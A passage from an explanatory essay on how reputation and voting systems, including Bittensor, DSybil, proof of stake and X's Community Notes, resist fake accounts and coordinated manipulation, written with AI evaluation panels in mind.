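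Resnick and Sami's influence limiter starts new accounts with almost no influence and lets them earn more by improving predictions. They designed it for websites that recommend books or films, but an organiser can also apply it to a panel's running estimate of whether an answer breaks a rule. The organiser processes the ratings one at a time and records how far each one moves the estimate. When the truth is known, the organiser raises each account's balance by the amount its ratings reduced the error, or lowers it by the amount they increased the error. A trader in a prediction market similarly profits by moving the price towards the right answer.

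The organiser chooses *n*, the number of false accounts to withstand, and *c*, the total damage to accept from them. Each account starts with a balance of *c*/*n*. For each new item, the limiter reduces an account's effect on the estimate until the most damage the account could do is no greater than its balance. An account can therefore never do more than *c*/*n* of damage beyond the good it has already done, and *n* accounts together can never do more than *c* beyond the good they have done.

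Suppose *n* is 100, *c* is 1, and the organiser measures damage as the increase in squared error. A newcomer has a balance of 0.01 and is sure that an answer breaks the rule, while the current estimate is 50%. Moving the estimate to 90% would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81 if the newcomer were wrong, so the limiter allows a move only to about 51%. If the newcomer is right, the balance almost doubles. The newcomer can move an estimate from 50% to 57% after three correct judgements of this kind, to 71% after five, and to more than 90% after seven.

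Copying earns nothing under this scheme, because once the first of twelve false accounts has moved the estimate to the right answer, the other eleven cannot improve it. Splitting helps only because each account brings its own starting balance, so the organiser has to set *n* in advance. Resnick and Sami also show that raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

The early restrictions waste honest judgements. The newcomer in the example was right from the first day but needed seven answers to gain full influence. If the organiser wanted to withstand 10,000 false accounts instead of 100, the newcomer would need about fourteen. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*), and that any rule with the same protection must lose information at that rate in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random.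 Some of them will look well informed for a while by chance, so a safe rule has to limit every rater's influence until that rater has a long record. A rule able to withstand an unlimited number of false accounts would therefore have to ignore all raters.

Suppose the panel's five honest members have earned full influence and their unanimous votes have put the estimate at 99%. Twelve new accounts with balances of 0.01 can lower it only to about 65%, which doesn't change the verdict, but twenty-five could reverse it. The organiser should therefore set *c* below the damage of one reversed verdict, about 0.25 here. With *c* at 0.2 and *n* at 100, a hundred new accounts would leave the estimate at 55%.

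That protection covers new accounts, but not accounts that have built up a balance. The limiter bounds only the net damage over all items, so an attacker can be helpful on many easy answers and then use the whole balance to do damage on the one that matters. The measure also includes only the immediate effect of each rating. If false accounts give an obvious answer before the honest evaluators do, they earn credit for improvements that would have happened without them. A rating can also mislead later raters, a problem Resnick and Sami leave to future work.

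*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol in which the worst-case loss to each honest user does not depend on the number of users. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, even groups with incompatible tastes, so it would suit questions on which evaluators' values differ. However, the protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, not the total damage from all of them.

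### DSybil

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, starts from a different weakness in reputation systems. False accounts can earn trust with votes that help nobody. An account in a trial period can cast ten correct votes that don't count and then start lying. After the trial, it can keep earning trust by voting for items that are already popular. DSybil therefore rewards votes only when the user still needs help.

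The system serves a reader who wants some good news stories from a long list. Accounts vote only for stories they consider good, and DSybil keeps its own trust values for each reader. Every account starts with zero trust. In each round, the system works as follows:

1. It adds up the trust of the accounts that voted for each story. If any story's total reaches a fixed threshold, it recommends one of those stories. Otherwise it picks a story at random.
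2. The reader reports whether the story was good.
3. If the story was bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If the story was good but its total was below the threshold, the system shares a small, fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
5. If the story was good and had reached the threshold, nothing changes, because the reader already had enough help.

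Because the fourth step divides a fixed amount of starting trust among new accounts, a million of them receive no more in total than one would. The fifth step stops false accounts from building trust by joining a safe majority. It can also prevent honest voters from earning trust, and attackers can exploit this by voting for good stories early.

Yu and colleagues prove that this harm is limited. Each useful honest voter needs only a certain number of doublings to reach the threshold alone, so there can be only so many rounds in which a good story falls short of it. Attackers can gain trust only in those rounds, and every time they use it to push a bad story over the threshold, they lose half of what they used. In the worst case, the expected number of bad recommendations over the reader's whole time with the system is at most

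((1 + 2*p*) / (*p* × *f*)) × *D* × log₂(4(*W* + *M*)),

with the logarithm rounded up. Here *p* is the smallest share of good stories in any round, *W* is the largest number of honest voters on a story and *M* the largest number of false ones. *D* is the smallest number of honest voters with the reader's taste who between them have voted for a fraction *f* of the good stories.

For example, with *p* = 0.5, *f* = 0.6, *D* = 5 and *W* = 1,000, the limit is about 730 bad recommendations when a story has a million false voters, and 1,200 when it has ten billion. Multiplying the false accounts by 10,000 therefore raises the limit by less than two thirds. Yu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate of growth.

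In a test on a year of data from Digg, a site where readers vote for news stories, about 12% of the system's recommendations were bad. Each story had up to ten billion false voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The share of bad recommendations fell to about 6% if the reader had used the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4% after a month, because honest voters could earn trust before the attackers arrived.

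DSybil allows unlimited false accounts over time but assumes a limit on how many vote for any one story, so it does not contradict Resnick and Sami's proof that no system can withstand unlimited false accounts. The harm it permits still grows with that limit. To enforce the limit, Yu and colleagues suggest making each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once a story attracts too many votes. An attacker would then need a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes.

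The guarantee also requires a few honest people who share the reader's taste to vote on a large share of the good stories. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in several large recommendation systems, where a small minority of users cast many of the votes. A new AI evaluation site might not have such a minority yet. The reader must also stay long enough for trust to build and be able to tell afterwards whether a story was good.

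DSybil can't be used to decide whether a particular answer breaks a rule, because it only chooses among options and can ignore most of them. It would suit an auditor who receives thousands of public reports about a model's failures and can check 20 a day. Each check shows whether a report was genuine, and the voters who recommended it gain or lose trust. The auditor could tolerate a few hundred wasted checks over a year. An organiser making a release decision can't learn from early mistakes in this way.

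## How distributed systems decide whose vote counts

The influence limiter and DSybil let an account gain influence only after someone has learned whether its judgements were right. Many computer networks have to count votes even though no one ever finds out which were right, so their designers have tied voting power to something an outsider can't easily multiply, such as a place on a membership list, money, or links to people others already trust.

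### A fixed list of members

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied how machines can agree when some are faulty. They assumed that a faulty machine may do anything, including telling different machines different things, which is now called a Byzantine fault. They proved that *n* machines can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than *n*/3 are faulty. Signed messages relax this limit if every message arrives on time, but not if nobody knows how long messages may take.

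Suppose four servers keep the log of the panel's votes and one may be faulty. The others can't wait for all four to answer, because the faulty one may stay silent, so they accept a version of the log once three servers have confirmed it. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, and at least one of those is working. A working server never confirms two conflicting versions, so the network can't accept both. With only three servers, two confirmations would have to be enough, but two groups of two might share only the faulty server, which could confirm a different version to each group.

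This works only if someone has fixed the list of members. An outsider who can add identities freely can make up a third of the total by adding half as many as there are honest members. A hundred honest servers would fail against 50 false ones, and five honest servers would fail against three.

A fixed list suits a small panel or a state register of auditors, where someone checks each member before admission, but whoever keeps the list decides who votes. The method also guarantees only that the members hold the same record, so they may all agree on a wrong verdict about a drug dose.

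### Money as voting power

Many blockchains, which are shared records that no single operator keeps, let anyone join. They weight each member's vote by the money that member has deposited, a system called proof of stake. The members who vote are called validators. Splitting a deposit across several accounts gains no votes, so the one-third limit applies to deposited money instead of accounts, and an attacker has to buy enough of the currency to reach it.

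The obvious drawback of weighting votes by stake is that money tends to collect in a few hands. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) reports that about 20 validator identities held more than a third of the stake on Solana, a large blockchain, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they could have stopped the network from confirming transactions. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) examined ten blockchains and found voting weight concentrated among a few validators. It proposed weighting validators by the square root of their stake, but this lets a validator gain weight by splitting its stake among several identities.

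Deposits also let a network punish validators. If a validator signs two contradictory records, the signatures prove the offence and the network can confiscate the deposit, a penalty known as slashing. An evaluation panel could also confiscate a deposit from a member who signs two opposite verdicts on the same answer. It could not penalise a mistaken verdict this way until someone established the correct one.

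Slashing can bring back the incentive to split a deposit across accounts. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, studies networks where one deposit backs several services at once. Suppose an attack needs 100 coins and the attacker has deposited 200. The attacker can split the deposit evenly between two accounts and attack from only one, which puts 100 coins at risk instead of all 200.

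The network could instead take from each account only the coins the attack could not have succeeded without. If an attack needs 150 coins and the attacker uses a single account of 200, the attacker loses 150. If the attacker uses four accounts of 50, each loses nothing, because the attack would have succeeded without any one of them. Taking the same fraction from every attacking account, here 75%, removes the benefit of splitting coins across accounts but can leave a reason to hold some coins back. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both. A panel that takes deposits from its members therefore still needs to know which accounts share an owner.

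### Bittensor

Bittensor uses stake to weight judgements about AI. It is a network of separate markets, called subnets, each for a task such as generating text or images. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Participants called miners do the AI work, and validators score it. The network pays out newly created coins, 41% to a subnet's miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner.

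A validator could cheat by giving high scores to a miner it owns. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the rule meant to prevent this. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators together holding at least half the stake matched or exceeded. It then lowers every score above that level to it.

Suppose the five panel members are validators, each with 100 points to divide among the miners, and Emma secretly owns one of the miners.

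| Validator | Share of stake | Points for Emma's miner | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 20% | 12 | 10 |
| Chloe | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Dan | 15% | 9 | 9 |
| Emma | 15% | 60 | 10 |

Emma and Ben hold only 35% of the stake, so 12 points is too high. Adding Ana brings the total to 65%, so the limit is 10. The miner's stake-weighted average falls from 17.4 to 9.5, close to the 9.8 that the other four would have given it. Emma also loses income, because a validator's pay depends on its scores after clipping, and the 50 points she gave her own miner earn her nothing.

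The rule cuts high scores but doesn't raise low ones. If Emma gave a rival miner zero while everyone else gave it 10, the miner's average would still fall to 8.5, although Emma would give up her earnings from that miner. If she held more than half the stake, the highest score with majority support would be zero, and the network would cut everyone else's scores for the rival to zero.

An honest majority is less secure when its members disagree. Bittensor ran simulations in which honest validators held 60% of the stake and tried to keep that share. Honest miners had to supply 60% of the network's useful work when validators on the same side all gave a miner the same score. When scores varied by 40% of their average, honest miners had to supply 73%, because honest disagreement made cheating harder to detect. Judgements about AI safety probably vary at least as much.

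#### Why validators copied one another

The rule pays validators for agreeing with the majority, and their scores used to be public. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how large validators exploited this by waiting for the others' scores, calculating the stake-weighted median for each miner and submitting it as their own score. Honest validators' scores always differ a little from the median, so the copiers earned more per coin than any of them without testing any miners. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation behind the network, shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a validator earns the most in any one round by reporting the consensus.

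Copying does not change the result at first, since the copiers repeat what other validators found. But it leaves fewer and fewer validators evaluating miners themselves, and the mistakes of those few then appear to have wide support. Bad miners also keep their income for longer, and good new miners wait longer for recognition.

Subnet owners can now make validators submit their scores in encrypted form, which the network reveals after a delay, so a validator that copies others' scores has only old ones to work from. A copier who gives up has to hand its stake to another validator, which by default keeps 18% of the earnings. Copying therefore remains attractive until the delay makes it pay about 18% less than honest scoring.

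The delay is useless if miners' rankings hardly change, because last week's scores are still accurate. For the same reason, hiding votes would work well on the panel of five, which judges a new answer each time, but less well for evaluators who rank the same few AI models every week. Opentensor also suggests inserting occasional tests with known answers, in effect gold items with fines, but left this idea for future work. If one judgement in 50 is a test, the penalty for failing it has to be about 50 times what a validator gains from one dishonest judgement.

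#### Who holds the stake

The scheme relies on honest validators holding most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined daily records of 121,567 wallets across the 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority.

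These figures overstate the concentration among voters, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person can also own several wallets, so it may take fewer people than wallets to control a subnet.

Lui and Sun also found that validators' pay had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake and about 0.5 with how closely they agreed with the median. Neither correlation shows whether the network paid good evaluators more, since a validator can agree with the median perfectly by copying it. Miners' pay correlated more strongly with their own stake than with the scores validators gave them.

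Lui and Sun propose making takeovers harder by capping how much of a wallet's stake counts, with the cap set to affect the richest 12% of wallets. In their data, this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority, but a rich holder could avoid the cap by moving coins into new wallets. Both work at FLock.io, which, like Bittensor, builds decentralised AI. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so concentration may have risen or fallen since.

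Bittensor also still depends on a fixed list. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* reports that one foundation runs the machines that write the network's record and only a small group called the Triumvirate can upgrade its software. Under a co-founder's June 2026 plan, the network would be fully decentralised by about December 2027. Stake decides whose scores count, but until the network is decentralised, a few organisations could change that rule.

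Weighting evaluators' votes by stake is most dangerous when the party being evaluated is rich. An AI developer could easily outbid a panel of toxicologists for votes on its own model.

### Trust that flows from known members

Networks can also base voting power on whom members trust. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, was designed for file-sharing networks. Each member rates the others from experience, and the system converts the ratings into shares that add up to 1. It then weights each member's ratings by that member's own score. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of member *i*'s trust that goes to member *j*, then *j*'s score is

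*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ + *a**p*ⱼ.

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of trust that the organiser gives *j* in advance, and *a* is the weight of that trust. Everyone's score depends on everyone else's, so the system starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores settle.

Suppose Ana gives 80% of her trust to Ben and 20% to Chloe. Ben divides his equally between Ana and Chloe, and Chloe gives all of hers to Ben. The organiser trusts only Ana in advance, with *a* at 0.2. The scores settle at 0.365 for Ana, 0.412 for Ben and 0.223 for Chloe. Ben's score is 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.365 + 1 × 0.223), or 0.412.

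The next table shows what happens if Ben and Chloe instead give all their trust to each other.

| Member | Honest ratings, nobody trusted in advance | Honest ratings, Ana trusted in advance | Ben and Chloe collude, nobody trusted in advance | Ben and Chloe collude, Ana trusted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.238 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Ben | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.500 | 0.427 |
| Chloe | 0.286 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0.373 |

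Without a member trusted in advance, the pair end up with all the trust in the network, because trust flows to them from Ana and never flows out. Trusting Ana in advance guarantees her a fifth of the trust, but the pair still get the rest because she vouches for them. If she stopped, their scores would fall to zero. EigenTrust therefore depends heavily on the organiser choosing the right people to trust in advance, and on those people being careful about whom they vouch for.

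#### Counting the links to the false region

SybilGuard, published by Haifeng Yu and colleagues in 2006, uses the structure of a social network to guard against false accounts. An outsider can create a million accounts and link them to one another freely, but must persuade an honest person to accept each link outside that group. The false accounts therefore form a cluster with only a few links to the rest of the network. Yu and colleagues published a more efficient version, SybilLimit, in 2008.

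Both systems use random routes from friend to friend. An honest member accepts a stranger if their routes meet as the system requires. Few links connect honest members to false accounts, so routes that start among honest members seldom reach the false ones. Each member also fixes in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming one. Routes that arrive through the same link therefore continue together, and a thousand false accounts behind that link get little more reach than one account would.

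SybilGuard and SybilLimit both limit how many false accounts an attacker can get accepted for each link to an honest member. In a network of *n* honest members, SybilGuard's limit grows roughly as √*n* × log *n*, while SybilLimit's grows only as log *n*. In tests on an artificial network of a million people, SybilLimit accepted about 1/200 as many false accounts as SybilGuard. Both guarantees fail if the attacker has too many links to honest members.

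SumUp, from 2009, applies a similar idea directly to votes. It treats friendships as pipes that carry votes to a trusted collector. Pipes near the collector are wide enough for many honest votes, but each pipe farther out carries only one. The system is therefore very unlikely to collect more false votes than there are links between false accounts and honest people. If the outsider has befriended three honest people, about three false votes arrive, however many accounts cast them. The system can also narrow a pipe after votes it carried turn out to be false.

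#### What real social networks look like

These guarantees assume that honest people form one well-connected region and that false accounts have trouble joining it. Later measurements contradicted both assumptions.

In 2010, Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues measured how many steps a random route needs before it could be almost anywhere in several real social networks. It usually needed many more than the designers had assumed, particularly in networks whose links reflect real acquaintance. Longer routes reach more honest people but are also more likely to enter the region of false accounts. The same year, Bimal Viswanath and colleagues found that defences of this kind mostly work by identifying the community around a trusted member. Honest people in another community, such as toxicologists working in a different country, can therefore look as distant as false accounts.

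False accounts also had many honest friends. In 2011, Zhi Yang and colleagues studied confirmed false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had befriended ordinary users and had no links to other false accounts. The same year, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran an experiment with about a hundred automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, and up to 80% of the users they approached accepted their friend requests.

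A friendship on a social network is therefore a weak basis for votes about AI. Links that people make more carefully, such as joint publications or formal recommendations, may work better. But they are rarer, and a panel that relied on them would exclude many competent newcomers.

### Collecting many weak proofs

Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, combined many pieces of evidence about donors' identities. In its funding rounds, small donations from the public determined how projects shared a larger pool of money. The formula used square roots, so donors could increase a project's share by splitting their donations across fake accounts. Under the basic version, a hundred accounts that each gave $1 counted for a hundred times as much as one that gave $100.

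From 2022, donors could collect "stamps" in a Gitcoin Passport by showing, for example, that they controlled an established account on another site or had passed an identity check. Each stamp added points, and evidence that was harder to fake earned more. Gitcoin used the total to decide whether to match a donation, often requiring 20 points. A stamp could count for only one passport at a time, so a cheat couldn't use the same account for several passports at once.

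Honest people benefit from having a choice of stamps, because someone who lacks a passport or doesn't want to scan their eyes can collect others. But an outsider has the same choice and will buy the cheapest set of stamps that reaches the threshold.

Adding the points also treats each stamp as independent evidence. Someone who sells old social media accounts may include the email addresses and phone numbers that go with them, so three stamps may show little more than one. Gitcoin later supplemented the scores with formulas that reduced matching funds when donors tended to support the same projects. This makes a group of false accounts less useful, but it also reduces the influence of honest people in a close community. On an evaluation site, the same formulas would reduce the weight of experts who agree because they are right.

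### Payments as evidence of trust

Two systems from 2026 use payments between AI agents to decide which strangers an agent should trust, because a payment costs money and accepting a friend request does not.

*AgentValve* gives each agent a limited amount of trust in others, and a payment to a stranger has to follow links with enough trust to cover it. The system reserves that amount until the payer has judged the service. If the payer is satisfied, the trust becomes available again and the payer gains a direct link to the provider. If not, the trust along the path is permanently lost. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, adding up to 10,000 false identities did not increase the amount that honest agents could lose at one time.

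The limit applies only at any one moment, so if payers don't notice fraud before a deadline, the system restores the trust and the same provider can cheat them again. This would be a serious problem for AI evaluators, whose mistakes may take months to appear. Honest users also lose opportunities. On the Ethereum network, which had only 1,055 members, no route had enough trust for 44% of the payments tested. Even under the most permissive limits tested, the system admitted only half of the payments.

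#### Anduin

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried to derive ratings from payments that agents had already made. They used 66 million payments that 162,882 buyers made over 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments went through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a service as part of a web request. The median payment was one cent, and the total was $6.1 million.

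Anduin rates a new provider separately for each buyer, using payments from other customers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. One other customer has paid $8 to that service and $8 to a new search service, and another has paid $1 to each. The best-performing version of Anduin multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of these customers, two, to get $8. It then calculates how much money could flow through the payments to the search service. The result is 8, which becomes the search service's rating for that buyer.

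An attacker who owns the search service can invent customers and have them pay it any amount, since the money comes back to the attacker. But the false customers must also pay the translation service, and the attacker loses that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that a false provider's rating can't exceed the amount the attacker loses this way, however many customers the attacker invents.

To estimate the cost of an attack, they added a false provider to 90 days of real payments and calculated the cheapest way to raise its rank for 813 buyers. Under Anduin, ranking it first for all of them would have cost $8,259, or 20% of what these buyers had spent. The same attack would have cost $358 if the system only counted shared customers. Anduin was also almost as accurate as this simple count under the payment weights used for the comparison. It ranked the provider that a buyer chose next first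 for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for the simple count.

The protection is weaker against less ambitious attacks. Getting into the top 25 for every buyer cost $554, and that ranking may be enough for an attacker if buyers try several providers. Ranking first for only the largest buyer cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. These sums could deter someone selling one-cent services but not someone who wants to influence a decision about a major AI model.

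The calculation also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers a buyer already uses. An attacker could run a useful, cheap service for a few months until buyers had paid it, and then send false customers' money through it at almost no cost. The accuracy test covered only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, because it required buyers who tried an established provider that was new to them within the next month. Buyers with no payment history get no ratings.

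All the researchers worked at Circle at the time. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar agents used for most of these payments, so it has an interest in showing that payment records are useful. The accuracy test shows that Anduin can predict which provider a buyer will choose, but it doesn't measure whether the provider does good work.

That difference matters if an organiser wants to rate evaluators the same way, because the polluting factories in Gujarat kept paying auditors who reported false readings.

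## Community Notes as a working example

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, combines account checks, pseudonyms, track records and weighted ratings in one large public service. Volunteers called contributors write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The system started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Almost 1.3 million people have enrolled, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, and more than 280,000 have written a note. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

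### Joining and earning the right to write

X accepts only volunteers who have used the site for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept to its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). An X executive said in testimony on openparliament.ca that the company admits applicants at random every week. Meta requires contributors to be over 18 and to have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, according to its *Community Notes* (updated September 2026). Meta also admits people gradually and at random from a waitlist, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

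These rules slow an outsider down, because new accounts can't join for six months and nobody can predict when an applicant will be admitted. But they don't ensure that each contributor is a different person. Someone with several old accounts and several phone numbers can apply with all of them. Two-factor authentication protects an account from thieves but doesn't show that its owner has no other accounts. Meta also lets Facebook Pages join, although one person can run many Pages.

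Birdwatch contributors originally signed notes with their usernames. The Verge's *Twitter introduces aliases for contributors to its Birdwatch moderation program* reports that they overwhelmingly preferred aliases, and that women and Black contributors felt this most strongly. Meta publishes notes without author names, though it says it may later offer profiles with a display name and a record of past contributions.

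New contributors on X can rate notes but not write them. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, they start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and raise it by reliably identifying helpful and unhelpful notes. They can write notes once their score reaches five, but they can lose that ability if others find their notes unhelpful.

X also keeps contributors from erasing a bad record by deleting their notes, since deleted notes still count under its *Contributor helpfulness scores*. Meta treats a contributor who leaves and rejoins more than 30 days later as new, so anyone with a bad record can drop it in about a month. Meta publishes neither its algorithm nor its ratings (ISD, *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025), so outsiders can't tell how much a record matters there.

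### How the model scores a note

The scoring model explains each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is μ, the rater's leniency is *i*ᵤ and the note's helpfulness is *i*ₙ. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ, which raises the predicted rating when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.

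The software chooses all the values together, without being given anyone's viewpoint, so that the predicted ratings come as close as possible to the real ones. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting viewpoints typically correspond to political orientation. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the basic rule for showing a note is that its helpfulness must be above 0.40 and its viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

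The software also penalizes large values, with a penalty five times as high for helpfulness (0.15) as for viewpoint (0.03). Support from only one side could mean that the note is good or that it suits that side. Because of the difference in penalties, the calculation attributes most of this support to viewpoint.

Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and raters have a viewpoint of 0.8 on one side and −0.8 on the other. The table shows the best-fitting values for a note after ten ratings, with those numbers held fixed.

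| Ratings | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ten "helpful", all from one side | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Nine "helpful" from one side, one "helpful" from the other | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Five "helpful" from each side | 0.70 | 0 |
| Five "helpful" from one side, five "not helpful" from the other | 0.26 | 0.60 |

In the first row, everyone liked the note, but its helpfulness is far below 0.40. The predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.74, or 0.97, and most of that comes from the shared viewpoint. A thousand more supporters from the same side would hardly change the result. Replacing one supporter with someone from the other side who also likes the note more than triples its helpfulness, because a shared viewpoint cannot explain that rating. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, so one supporter from the other side would not be enough for X to show the note.

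The influence of a vote therefore depends on who else voted the same way. The logarithmic weights for the panel of five depended only on each member's accuracy, which the organiser had to measure against known answers. Weighting by agreement across viewpoints needs no known answers, so an organiser can use it for questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Which raters count

X scores notes in two rounds, and the second includes only ratings from contributors who pass a filter. In the September 2024 version of its documentation, X requires at least ten ratings and a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. The score is

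(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

where *t* is the contributor's number of valid ratings and *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The penalty, *h*, counts notes that the contributor rated helpful but that other raters clearly marked as harassing or abusive. A contributor with 15 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.75 and passes. If one of that contributor's "helpful" ratings went to an abusive note, the score falls to 0.25. The code that Truong and colleagues used, from June 2025, still required raters to match the final status at least two thirds of the time.

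A rating is valid only if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received a status. This stops contributors from improving their scores by copying verdicts that are already public. Contributors who write notes must also have at least five notes with "Helpful" status for every one with "Not Helpful" status, and an average note score of at least 0.05.

The filter weights all raters above the cutoff equally, so a score of 0.66 counts as much as one of 0.99, while a score of 0.65 counts for nothing. This keeps a few highly rated contributors from dominating, but it still rewards conformity, as any score based on consensus does. Scores are also based only on notes that eventually received a clear verdict, about 12% of notes as of January 2025, so a contributor's score is weak evidence of how well they judge disputed notes.

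### Errors with honest raters, and with dishonest ones

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so Truong and colleagues simulated the whole system with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They gave these true values for helpfulness, leniency and viewpoint, and generated about 1.8 million ratings using the same assumptions as X's model. They ran X's published code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

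The code works well when it has enough data. In a smaller test where 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the code withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it withheld about 40% of the helpful notes even in mild conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Many errors may have been small, though. In an unpolarised test, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones the code should have published.

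Truong and colleagues next added bad raters, who judged weak notes honestly but voted against notes that deserved publication. The filter removed most of them as long as they made up less than about 10% of all raters. When about 12% of raters behaved this way every time, the system withheld every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. If bad raters did this only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to cause the same failure.

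The filter fails because it compares raters with verdicts that the raters produce. A few bad raters disagree with those verdicts and get removed. Once there are enough bad raters to change the verdicts, their ratings match and they pass. Honest raters may then look unreliable. Gold items would prevent this because their answers don't depend on how anyone votes.

X's June 2025 data covered 1,153,498 raters, 12% of whom would be about 138,000 people. An outsider would struggle to control that many accounts, but the bad raters in the simulation didn't need to coordinate. Fewer people rate notes on a single topic or in a less common language, so a smaller group might have a similar effect there. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers ran each combination only once and gave the bad raters perfect knowledge of which notes deserved publication.

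Raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress nearly all of that side's helpful notes. As few as 5% could suppress 90% of them, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Notes from the other side were hardly affected. The publication rate of the targeted notes fell from around 20% to around 1%, which an organiser could notice if it could reliably tell which side each note belonged to.

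CJR's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on X as not helpful. The note had "Helpful" status at the time and lost it about a day later. CJR reports at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Notes also lose their status for other reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked.

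### Faking agreement between opponents

Selvam and colleagues tested how easily a small group could get a poor note published under the core scoring model. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which runs the program, and the lead author was an intern there. They know the system well but have an interest in it appearing secure.

X infers a contributor's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so one principal can run several accounts whose histories make them look like political opponents. When those accounts later support the same note, the model counts this as agreement between the two sides. In a simulation, the inferred viewpoints of accounts under common control spanned much of the range found on X. This is a severe failure of the splitting test, since a single account can be on only one side.

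The researchers measured the danger using X's real ratings up to January 2025. They examined notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% could have crossed the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The proportion was 7.0% if the false accounts had only the range of viewpoints achieved in the simulation.

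Lower-quality notes were much harder to push over the threshold. In the lowest quarter, at most 1% could have crossed it, and no note that the model already scored as clearly unhelpful could have. Across all notes below the threshold, the proportion was 27% to 32%, so most of the danger lies with borderline notes. "Lower quality" here means a low score under X's model, and some of these notes may be accurate.

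Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts would cost $30.50, with $3 each for a month's phone service and five cents for each rating. An account must also be at least six months old to join. Sellers verify phone numbers for ordinary X accounts for about ten cents, but these numbers may not qualify because Community Notes accepts only numbers from trusted carriers.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's estimated helpfulness. The rating can change the model's estimate of the note's viewpoint, which in turn changes the helpfulness estimate. An honest contributor who votes against a bad note could therefore help to publish it, though only when the earlier ratings form an unusual pattern.

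### Defences on X

X responded before the study appeared by introducing a check called population sample filtering. Contributors can rate any note, so an outsider can send all their accounts to the same one. X also requests ratings from contributors, and the new check recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. It blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, this prevents interested parties from choosing what they judge. If X requested ratings from 1% of contributors, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost to about $3,000. That figure comes from a cost model, not observed attacks, and someone trying to influence an election could easily afford it.

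The 10.7% result leaves out several other protections:

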